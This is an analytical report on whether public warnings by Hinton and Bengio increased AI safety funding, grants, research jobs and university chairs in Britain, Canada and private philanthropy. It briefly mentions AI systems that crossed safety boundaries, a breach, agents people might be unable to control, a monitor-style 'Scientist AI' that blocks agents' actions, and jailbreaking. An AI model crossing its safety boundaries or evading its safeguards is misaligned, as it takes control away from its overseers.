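The Canadian government first promised money specifically for AI safety on 7 April 2024, almost a year after Sunak's £100 million. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024), from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), divides the package into C$2 billion for computing, C$350 million for helping businesses adopt AI and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for safety. CIFAR connected the safety money with the Bletchley Declaration, which Canada had signed at the British summit.

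That November the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal, with the C$50 million to be spent over five years. He meant it to address the risks of disinformation, computer security breaches and election interference. In the Government of Canada's announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), Bengio called substantial investment in safety research essential and the institute "an important step".

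His statement is good evidence that he approved, but it does not show that he had asked for the money or that ministers acted because he did. He had asked for public funding only in general terms, by signing the pause letter. He also had standing in Ottawa, since he founded Mila, one of three institutes through which the federal government has run its AI strategy since 2017. It is plausible that he spoke privately with a minister, but there is no public record of it. Canada may instead have been following other countries, which would explain the institute at least as well. Britain and the United States had both announced safety institutes at Bletchley, and Canada's opened about a week before the international network of such institutes first met.

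CIFAR received C$27 million, a little over half of the institute's budget, to distribute to researchers. In 2025 it paid out C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026), less than half of the C$5.4 million that an even spread over five years would have meant. Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that ten projects each received C$100,000 for one year, enough for up to two postdoctoral researchers. If those ten are among the 12, the other two share C$1.4 million.

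The projects include work on foreign interference, misinformation and models that memorise private information. One is on aligning AI systems with human values. Bengio leads another, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

The programme's co-directors had chosen these priorities deliberately. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave for later the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. Bengio had signed a warning about that possibility in May 2023. If his endorsement had moved the government, one would expect the money to go to research on that risk. Instead, most of it went to problems ministers were already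 considering, as with Britain's Systemic Safety Grants.

### LawZero

Bengio's role in LawZero, by contrast, is clear. He launched it out of Mila in June 2025 with about US$30 million from philanthropists, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That August, a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

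LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to work out what is probably true and show its reasoning, without having goals of its own. Most leading companies are instead building agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Scientist AI could judge an agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones, a role similar to that of ARIA's gatekeeper. The Alignment Project is paying for two parts of the system. One tracks where claims in web data come from and how far to trust them, so that the model does not treat opinion as fact. The other is a pair of components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, which communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange.

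Public money followed within a year of the launch:

- In February 2026 Canada and Germany agreed to cooperate on AI and named LawZero's work as a possible joint project. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) introduces it as the creation of a "Turing Prize winner".
- That month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also said that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which had some 30 employees and wanted more than 200. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported this on 19 February, and other press reports suggested a sum of more than C$100 million.
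- On 16 September the two governments promised up to C$300 million. LawZero (2026) plans to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies.

The upper figure is six times the five-year budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the funding is "up to" that amount and could be much less. Neither LawZero's announcement nor BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* gives each country's share. Some of the money will pay for computing equipment.

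Ministers again talked about independence from foreign technology. Solomon wanted AI built "on Canadian terms", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also wanted technological sovereignty, but he described Scientist AI as working "like an objective scientist" and as an alternative to autonomous agents that people might be unable to control. This is Bengio's argument, in almost the same terms. No other minister who funded these programmes came as close to citing a scientist's warning as a reason for the funding.

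The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 cannot have started this process, because the letter of intent came five months earlier, but it may have raised the sum. LawZero's announcement mentions recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries, and the C$300 million is well above what the press reported in February. However, the February reports concerned only Canada, and Germany's share could account for the whole difference.

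This funding can fairly be attributed to Bengio's participation, since LawZero would not exist without him. How much it adds to safety research depends on how the two governments would otherwise have spent the money. They wanted sovereign AI, and a data centre or an ordinary language-model company would also have served that purpose. Canada had spent little on safety until then, so most of its share would probably have gone to something else. Chatbots also played a part, since *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) begins the story of LawZero with Bengio trying ChatGPT.

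### The two countries compared

| Programme | First announced | Sum | Bengio's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | March 2023 | £100 million to start | Adviser from September 2023 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | First half of 2024 | £59 million over four years | Scientific director from August 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | C$50 million over five years, of which C$27 million through CIFAR | Welcomed it; leads one of the first ten CIFAR projects |
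| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million | None known |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | None known |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million, pooled | Adviser; LawZero has a grant |
| LawZero | February 2026 | Up to C$300 million, with Germany | Founder |

Britain committed £100 million of public money before Canada committed anything, and Canada's first commitment was only about £30 million at the exchange rate of the time. Yet two of the three most famous AI scientists of their generation worked in Canada, one of them as head of an institute that the government already funded, and neither worked in Britain. This suggests that a warning from a famous scientist was not enough to release public money. The comparison is rough because Britain has the larger economy, Sunak wanted a role for his country after it left the European Union, and much of his £100 million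 was not meant for safety at first. But the order of events is consistent with governments following their own economic plans and each other's lead in setting up institutes.

Bengio usually joined British programmes after their funding had been decided, as an adviser to the taskforce in 2023 and as ARIA's scientific director in 2024. The Alignment Project may be an exception, since he advised it from the start and could have helped shape it. His participation there could have improved the research or attracted better applicants, but it cannot have created the earlier budgets.

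Bengio's influence on public money is clearest when he had his own project for a government to fund. During 2023 and 2024, he signed letters and welcomed institutes that others had set up, and Canada promised C$50 million, most of it for problems that were not his main concern. He later founded LawZero, and within eight months the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it.

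## Philanthropic and company grants

Private donors funded AI safety research for years before governments did, and their grants have grown greatly since 2023. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors choose projects to support, lists 13 funders whose grants total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some of these funders give to others on the list, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Several of the 2026 figures are also targets.

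Over half of the 2026 sum will probably come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and helped fund NSF's programme. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook. The field has so few large donors that Hinton or Bengio could have changed the total by persuading a handful of people, so those donors' stated reasons for funding it matter.

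### Three counts of one funder's grants

There are three partial counts of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. Each uses its own definition, and none covers the whole period from before the endorsements to the present.

| What the count covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only, from staff | About $25M | About $25M by October | $46M | $157M | – |
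| Safety grants in the public database | – | About $46M | $63.6M | – | – |
| Technical research, security and field-building, from the funder | – | – | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |

The broadest count comes from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical figures for 2024 and 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical team at the time, estimated those for 2022 and 2023.

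In the database, which covers both years, grants grew 1.4-fold from 2023 to 2024, the first full year after the endorsements. Comparing the database's $46 million for 2023 with the funder's own figure of $168 million for 2024 gives 3.7-fold growth. The larger increase comes from the funder's figure also including security work and field-building (spending on training, events and organisations that bring more people into the field). The table also lists $46 million for another year, but that figure measures something different.

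The public database is also incomplete. Manifund could not find three of the most prominent recent grants in it. One of them, $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation, Resolution, is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. The entries change too. The 2025 total for one of the two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had moved grants to other years or categories.

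The billion dollars for 2026 consists of commitments. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If it books such grants in full when it makes them, part of the 2026 total will pay for research in 2027 and later.

The trend test has few usable figures from before spring 2023. Open Philanthropy's safety grants in the database since 2017 total about $336 million, or an average of $42 million to $48 million a year, depending on whether the count stops in 2024 or 2023. The $46 million for 2023 is therefore typical. Cotra's estimates also show little change between 2022 and 2023. The steep rise came in 2025, two years after Hinton left Google, when grants for technical research more than tripled.

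### Too few staff, and the loss of FTX

That delay does not rule out an effect from the endorsements, because Open Philanthropy could not have given much more to technical research in 2023. All three people who had run its technical grants left in 2021. Cotra took over in the autumn of 2022, just before FTX went bankrupt, and was soon working full-time on emergency grants to projects that had lost their FTX money. She returned to normal grantmaking in late January 2023. That September she was still the only grantmaker there who worked mainly on technical safety. She thought that with more staff her team's grants could "pretty readily double or more", and they nearly doubled in 2024.

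The tripling in 2025 followed a change in how the team worked. The team published a detailed request for proposals, shortened its approval process and made more than 200 grants. The chief executive wrote in a letter that the team acted then because better models had made safety experiments easier to run by early 2025, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising ideas. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact in 2026, although 43 of its employees now work on AI-focused grant teams.

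Applications would have responded sooner than grants, and there are signs that they did. When Open Philanthropy advertised jobs in autumn 2023, it mentioned more funding opportunities "following the global boom of interest in AI risk". Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give, received some 600 applications. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers used to complain of too few good projects but had begun to complain of too little money in the last month or two. He relied mostly on word of mouth, but the timing he described fits that of the endorsements well.

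They also fit the other causes. The "boom of interest" included the response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and FTX's collapse had left its former grantees looking for new funders. From February to August 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, and recipients later had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. Open Philanthropy's safety grants in the public database rose by $17.6 million between 2023 and 2024, a little over half of what FTX had provided in those seven months. So across the field, much of the growth in the year after the endorsements only replaced funding lost from FTX.

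The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, offers an imperfect test of whether funding holds up when a major donor withdraws but senior scientists keep endorsing the field. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 it switched from funding the fund directly to matching other people's donations, which it did only until early 2024. The fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Hinton and Bengio were warning the public throughout this period. But the fund's outgoing managers attributed their decision partly to friction inside their parent organisation, and other donors may have moved their money elsewhere.

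### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

The September 2026 post gives two main reasons for spending faster. First, "many experts have updated toward thinking transformative AI may arrive sooner", possibly within a few years. Second, new philanthropic money may soon reach the field, and organisations need time to grow before they can use it well. The head of grants adds that their own forecast has shortened, largely because of their daily use of AI, rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software and AI companies' revenue growth.

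It is unclear whether the remark about experts reflects the endorsements. The post does not name the experts, but they may well include Hinton and Bengio, who both said in 2023 that they expected powerful AI much sooner than they had before. However, the remark is about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it is dangerous, and many people who expect it soon are optimistic about it.

In his letter, the chief executive describes how he changed his mind about AI risk. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and American policy, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow down, but it continued. He cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete and Epoch's index of AI capabilities. He also came to trust people who expected advanced AI soon because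 they had predicted events better than he had, and he does not mention any scientist's prestige.

So the phrase mostly reflects the evidence that the experts saw. Their agreement may also have mattered in itself, because a donor learns more from seeing many specialists change their views in the same direction than from one benchmark. But Coefficient Giving employed people who could interpret the benchmarks themselves. It also had little need for a laureate to make the subject respectable, because it had funded AI safety since 2015 and its chief executive takes pride in its willingness to back topics that others find weird.

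Events in 2026 support this reading. In March the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his teams might spend their time starting organisations that would receive funding later. By September the total was on course to nearly triple. The funder committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Hinton and Bengio signed no major new joint statement in those six months. During that time, AI companies released stronger models, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and two of the funder's managers led a project to speed up grants. The September post mentions the breach only when describing Redwood's part in the investigation, so it is unclear whether the breach affected the budget.

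Biosecurity makes a useful comparison group, since the same people fund it from the same fortune and the AI endorsements were not about it.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | 2.1-fold | Over $1B expected |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | 2.2-fold | Over $150M by early September |

The two grew at almost the same rate in 2025. Spending on global health and farm animals is also rising, and according to the letter, Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, is eager to give faster. This suggests that much of the growth in AI grants comes from a donor who is spending more on everything. The comparison isn't perfect, because better AI models have made people worry more about biological weapons. AI grants also grew faster than the funder's total giving, which rose by a little over 50% in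 2025.

Endorsements might have more influence on future donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. Some of these donors may have first taken AI risk seriously because of Hinton. However, the letter attributes the expected surge in philanthropy to the AI boom, which makes people wealthier and also more worried about AI.

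### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is an example of a donor that was already committed to AI safety before 2023 and did not need to hire a large staff. It organises rounds in which outside assessors recommend grants, mostly to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Most of the money in those rounds has come from Jaan Tallinn, who also helped to fund LawZero.

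SFF's yearly totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026, according to Manifund. Not all of this is for AI safety. About $29 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The 2026 list includes longevity research and a project on animal communication.

The prior trend is short but usable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million and gave roughly $18 million in 2022, an increase of about $5.3 million a year. Continuing that increase gives $23 million for 2023 and $34 million for 2025. Excess growth is therefore 1.4 in 2023 and 1.0, meaning no excess, in 2025. If the trend instead follows the fund's average yearly growth rate, slightly more than doubling, it reaches $37 million in 2023 and over $160 million in 2025, and actual giving falls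 short in both years.

The 2023 total may be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $21 million in the first half of that year, and its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives $21.3 million for the second half, including $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants. The halves add up to about $42 million with Lightspeed and $33 million without it, so the yearly figure probably leaves Lightspeed out. With it included, excess growth in 2023 rises to 1.8 on the straight-line trend, and the total then stays flat in 2024 and falls in 2025. An endorsement might produce a burst in 2023, but one would also expect it from a donor who saw FTX's former grantees run out of money.

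In 2026, SFF's main round totaled more than twice the upper end of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Nearly all of the increase came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who provided $29 million and joined after SFF had announced the round with Tallinn as its only funder. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, slightly less than the $34.9 million expected from him in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

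Moskovitz was new to SFF but had been funding AI safety work through Open Philanthropy since 2015, so the 2023 endorsements can't be why he began supporting the field. His $29 million is best understood as an existing donor's money given through a different fund. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a newer fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Counting these funds as separate signs of growing support would exaggerate how many donors have changed their minds.

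### New funds and company money

Three new funds for safety research appeared between September and December 2023, soon enough after the endorsements that a link is plausible. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, later started its own programme.

| Fund | First grants or announcement | Size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | September 2023 | Over $30M raised | Filling urgent gaps quickly |
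| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10M | Independent research, and tests of advanced models by outsiders |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10M | Research on controlling and understanding advanced AI |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science | February 2025 | $10M | Making safety science an integral part of AI innovation |

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the Tactical Opportunities Fund. He would be a clear case of an endorsement creating a funder if he left finance because of something Hinton said, but Manifund gives only the fund's purpose, not his personal motive. The fund has made more than 150 grants with roughly one employee, so a shortage of staff did not hold it back as it did Open Philanthropy.

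Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, its safety fund also drew on four philanthropic partners, including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement that May, so the endorsement and the money came partly from the same people. The companies had other reasons to act. They announced the fund on 25 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, where governments would ask what they were doing about safety.

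The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose its most recent grants, announced in December 2025, from over 100 proposals. The fund now appears to be winding down, even though the scientists are still giving warnings and applicants are still interested. Its backers' enthusiasm seems to have determined its size.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports that Schmidt Sciences' programme aims to make safety part of AI innovation, which a science foundation could give as a reason at any time. The foundation's wider AI work includes speeding up the technology. The programme came four months after Hinton's Nobel Prize, but Schmidt Sciences had already put money into the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Its advisers include Cotra and Zhang, another sign that a small circle of people directs this money.

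Company grants were a minor part of the total at first. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's fund gave about $3 million and OpenAI's Fast Grants about $9.9 million, together 12% of the $111 million in a tally of that year's main grant programmes, including NSF's. The companies probably spent more on their own researchers. One estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller Conjecture is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It is based on the size of each safety team multiplied by the average wage, then doubled to cover offices, computing and other costs.

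By 2026 the promised grants were much larger and harder to verify. In June the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defence and the effect of AI on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients.

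On 13 October 2026, Nvidia committed computing power it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The scientists' letter on containment came out the same day, too late to have prompted the commitment. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly attacked Hinton's predictions the month before. Nvidia makes the chips that such research runs on, so it could support the research for commercial reasons without accepting Hinton's view of the danger.

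The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, also makes grants. It lists eight for 2025, worth $7.1 million in total, or about 2% of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments that year.

### Money that followed eminent people

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He announced at a press conference on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said the next day, in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using the publicity he now had to direct people into AI safety.

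Instead of taking up the OpenAI post, he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models (Hemmadi 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). The first semester begins in January 2027.

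Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, takes just as long on average to decide on career grants of at most $200,000. The Fields Medal very likely helped. The institute exists to draw leading mathematicians into safety research, and a Fields medallist can get them to reply to him, so his eminence was part of what the funder was paying for.

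Factors besides the medal also helped Tsimerman and Critch get their grant. Coefficient Giving had just simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Critch had set up SFF with Tallinn's support and was well known among the field's donors. Geoffrey Irving's organisation received $160 million, sixteen times as much as their grant, without a prize of that kind. Without the medal, Tsimerman and Critch might have received a smaller grant or waited a few months longer.

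Tsimerman's concern about AI also predates the medal. He had watched neural networks grow more powerful for a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He works at Hinton's university, but the article attributes his concern to the progress of the technology. Like LawZero, the grant is therefore a case of participation, in which an eminent scientist proposed to do safety work and a funder paid for it. The grant was about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year.

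The International Dialogues on AI Safety depend even more directly on eminence, since they are meetings of prominent scientists. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant is "to bring together leading scientists from around the world". The foundation would have had nothing to support if well-known scientists had been unwilling to attend. But the grants total $450,000 over two years and pay for meetings, so they add very little to the money available for research.

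## Faculty posts and research jobs

Most grants pay for researchers' time, so more money should mean more researchers. AI safety organisations had about 620 full-time-equivalent technical researchers in September 2025, according to one tally, up from about 300 in 2022. A permanent university post is a better sign that a subject has become respectable, but there is no public tally of AI safety professors, so the evidence for them consists of job advertisements and individual appointments.

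### Two headcounts, three years apart

The same author compiled both headcounts and in 2022 fitted a growth curve that projected 484 technical researchers for 2025. The actual count was 620, which is 136 more than projected, so excess growth is 620/484, or 1.28. About 50 of the extra 136 work at the British government's AI institute, founded in 2023. The endorsements may have helped turn the institute towards safety research, so they may be partly responsible for those jobs.

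The rest of the gap may come from the curve, which rose by about 28% a year but implied only about 230 researchers in 2022, when the author had counted 277 and rounded to 300. Growth from 300 to 620 in three years is 27% a year, almost the same as the earlier rate. By this calculation, there is no excess growth for the endorsements to explain.

Neither calculation is precise, because the two lists cover different people. The 2025 list includes eight university groups, with about 70 researchers, that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. This makes growth look faster than it was. But the 2022 count included about 80 people outside the named organisations, such as independent researchers and students. The 2025 list has few such people, which makes growth look slower.

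Many of the staff numbers are also guesses. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their size from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the lists give 25 researchers in 2022 and 10 in 2025, but a member of the centre put the current number nearer 18. They also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing and that plenty of academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The non-profit Apart Research is counted twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, but 620 is probably still too low.

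The author's graph is a weak guide to timing because it shows every organisation with its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. All 40 of the safety researchers listed for Anthropic, for example, appear in 2021. The graph shows slow growth until about 2020 and a steep rise afterwards, which would put the turning point three years before the endorsements. The number of organisations founded each year is a better guide. The table leaves out three groups that have closed and the duplicate entry.

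| Year founded | Organisations | Technical staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 14 | 134 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 |
| 2022 | 13 | 127 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136, of whom 50 at the British institute |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 24 |

Founders set up 22 of these organisations in 2021 and 2022, and 25 in 2023 and 2024. The true difference may be smaller still, since the later list leaves out some early organisations, such as Encultured AI, that were on the 2022 list. So the endorsements did not cause a surge in new organisations, though they may have made up for some that the loss of FTX's money prevented.

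As a rough comparison with AI as a whole, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or 41% a year. Technical safety staff grew more slowly than either. If the warnings had drawn people towards safety in particular, its share of the field would probably have risen, but it apparently fell. However, safety jobs depend on a few donors and could not have grown as fast as a company with a popular product.

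Jobs in AI policy, governance and advocacy grew faster, from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, and here the author's graph does bend upwards around 2023. About 195 of the 500 are at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including 85 at government bodies in Brussels, London and Washington. The endorsements, which reached ministers quickly, and ChatGPT could explain this timing equally well. Part of the increase also comes from looser counting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had 4 people on the first list and 25 on the second, and one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

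### University groups

The 2025 list includes 16 university research groups, and 15 of them date from before the endorsements.

| Founded | Groups |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford, closed 2024); Center for Human-Compatible AI and Jacob Steinhardt's group (Berkeley); David Krueger (Cambridge); Scott Niekum (Massachusetts); Stanford Center for AI Safety |
| 2020–2022 | Sharon Li (Wisconsin-Madison); Dawn Song (Berkeley); He He and Sam Bowman (New York University, Bowman's group closed 2024); Algorithmic Alignment Group and Max Tegmark (MIT); David Bau (Northeastern); Yaodong Yang (Peking); Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) |
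| 2023–2025 | Shi Feng (George Washington) |

The dates are approximate. The author dated the start of Bowman's group to 2020 in one list and 2022 in the other. The second list also gives 2023 for a research group in Prague that the first list had already included.

This table is weak evidence that universities stopped hiring safety researchers in 2023, because the list would hardly show such hiring even if it had continued. An assistant professor who started in 2024 may have two or three students and no group website, and will not turn up in a search for safety organisations. Shi Feng's group, with three people, is about as small as such a list can include.

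The list is even less useful for detecting established professors who changed subject. If a computer scientist opened a laboratory in 2018 and turned to safety in 2023 because Hinton's warning made it acceptable, the laboratory would still appear under 2018. Yet a respected colleague's opinion might influence such professors the most. A better measure would track individual professors' publications, starting before 2023.

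### What departments advertise for

Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has studied advertisements for computer science professors for ten years. His *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2023) covers those posted between August and mid-November 2023, the first hiring season after the endorsements. Wills found 423 institutions seeking about 879 tenure-track professors (those on the path to a permanent post). The total is an estimate because a fifth of the institutions advertised only "multiple" or "several" positions, and he assumed three or four at each.

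Artificial intelligence, together with data mining and machine learning, accounted for 21% of the positions, up from 18% a year earlier and the highest share in the study's history. But Wills did not count safety separately. The topics he grouped under AI include "Responsible AI", "Explainable AI" and the ethics of AI, but not safety or alignment. Either hardly any departments asked for those subjects by name in autumn 2023, or he filed those requests under a related topic.

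The rise in AI's share also overstates how many more AI professors universities wanted, because they were looking for fewer professors overall than in the record season before. *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, from the job board Academic Jobs, gives later figures of 588 positions for 2026, 29% of them in AI. It does not name its source, but the figures probably come from a later edition of Wills's study, because the 33% fall it reports since 2024 matches his total of 879. If the figures are right, the number of AI positions fell from roughly 185 to 171 while their share rose by eight percentage points. Departments that wanted a safety specialist therefore had fewer openings to offer.

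The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, runs the main annual survey of current faculty. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 at the departments it has followed since 2020. The survey gives faculty figures by rank, with no separate figure for AI safety, so the total would stay the same if a department replaced a database specialist with an alignment researcher.

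Some advertisements do include safety. The University of California, Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* lists "security, privacy and safety for AI" and the interpretability and controllability of AI systems among the subjects the university would consider. The University of Georgia is hiring one assistant professor in AI security and another in system security. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* invited applications from specialists in AI-driven cybersecurity, or in trustworthy, explainable or fair AI, for posts starting in autumn 2026.

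All three departments would accept someone who works on alignment, but they could also hire someone who has never thought about losing control of AI. Temporary research posts are more specific. The University of Pennsylvania has a one-year fellowship on the mathematics of aligning AI models, renewable if there is money, according to Wharton's *Job Opening*. At the University of Oxford, a research assistant's duties include safety alignment and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A professor can create posts like these with a single grant, whereas a permanent post commits a department for decades.

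### Named chairs and who paid for them

Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, made the most visible safety appointments. In 2024, its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society named AI safety researchers Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud to five-year chairs. The university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* traces the institute to a 2019 gift from business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, four years before the endorsements. Both researchers were already associate professors at the university, so the chairs gave them a title and a platform but added no one to the faculty.

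David Lie, who became the institute's director at the same time and later signed the October 2026 letter, wanted Toronto to be the primary place in Canada for AI safety research. He cited the contributions of Hinton and other scholars to machine learning, but nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned Hinton's warnings. The warnings may still have influenced the decision in private, since Hinton was a retired professor of the same university and the decision came a year after he left Google.

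The institute's first director, Gillian Hadfield, went to Johns Hopkins University as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. According to the biography *Gillian Hadfield*, she moved in 2024 and belongs to both the school of government and the computer science department. Few universities would have put "alignment" in the name of a senior chair a few years earlier. Hadfield now leads a group of computer scientists, cognitive scientists and legal scholars there. But because she left Toronto for this post, a count of new safety chairs would show growth where one person had changed universities.

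Waterloo made a similar change with an existing endowment. In August 2025 its engineering faculty gave two "updated" O'Donovan Chairs to Amir-Hossein Karimi, for trustworthy AI, and Sirisha Rambhatla, for "efficient, safe and adaptive" AI. Each chair provides C$100,000 a year for research over five years, or C$1 million for both. The associate dean explained that AI was transforming every aspect of engineering, according to the University of Waterloo's *New O’Donovan Chairs to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025). Karimi was already an assistant professor at Waterloo, and his research on reliable decision-making would have suited an engineering faculty regardless of what Hinton said.

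The chair that most clearly depended on Hinton's fame is for general AI research rather than safety. Google gave C$10 million for a Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence at Toronto and the university matched it, according to BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair*. U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* gives its purpose as speeding up the next breakthroughs and turning research into advances in health, sustainability and public life. The C$20 million total is 20 times the research money of the two Waterloo chairs. Hinton's reputation evidently helps raise money, but donors can attach his name to research that he thinks is moving too fast.

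Chairs in neighbouring subjects show how much universities were spending on AI anyway:

- The University of Virginia recruited David Danks, a philosopher of AI, from San Diego to a chair starting in January 2026. Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025) gives the reason as the ethical and societal implications of rapidly advancing AI.
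- The University of Oxford (2024) created a permanent chair in AI for Michael Wooldridge. Its donors said that Oxford's work on vaccines had inspired them.
- The software company MathWorks put US$2 million into a chair at the University of New Mexico, where its MATLAB program originated. New India Abroad describes the first holder, Pavithra Prabhakar, as an authority on machine learning for safety-critical systems.

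Prabhakar's work would meet the definition that NSF used for its safety programme, while Danks's chair is in AI ethics and Wooldridge's is in AI generally. All three appointments came after both the endorsements and the release of ChatGPT. They suggest that a university with a donor and an interest in AI would have created a chair without the warnings, which could at most have influenced the chair's subject.

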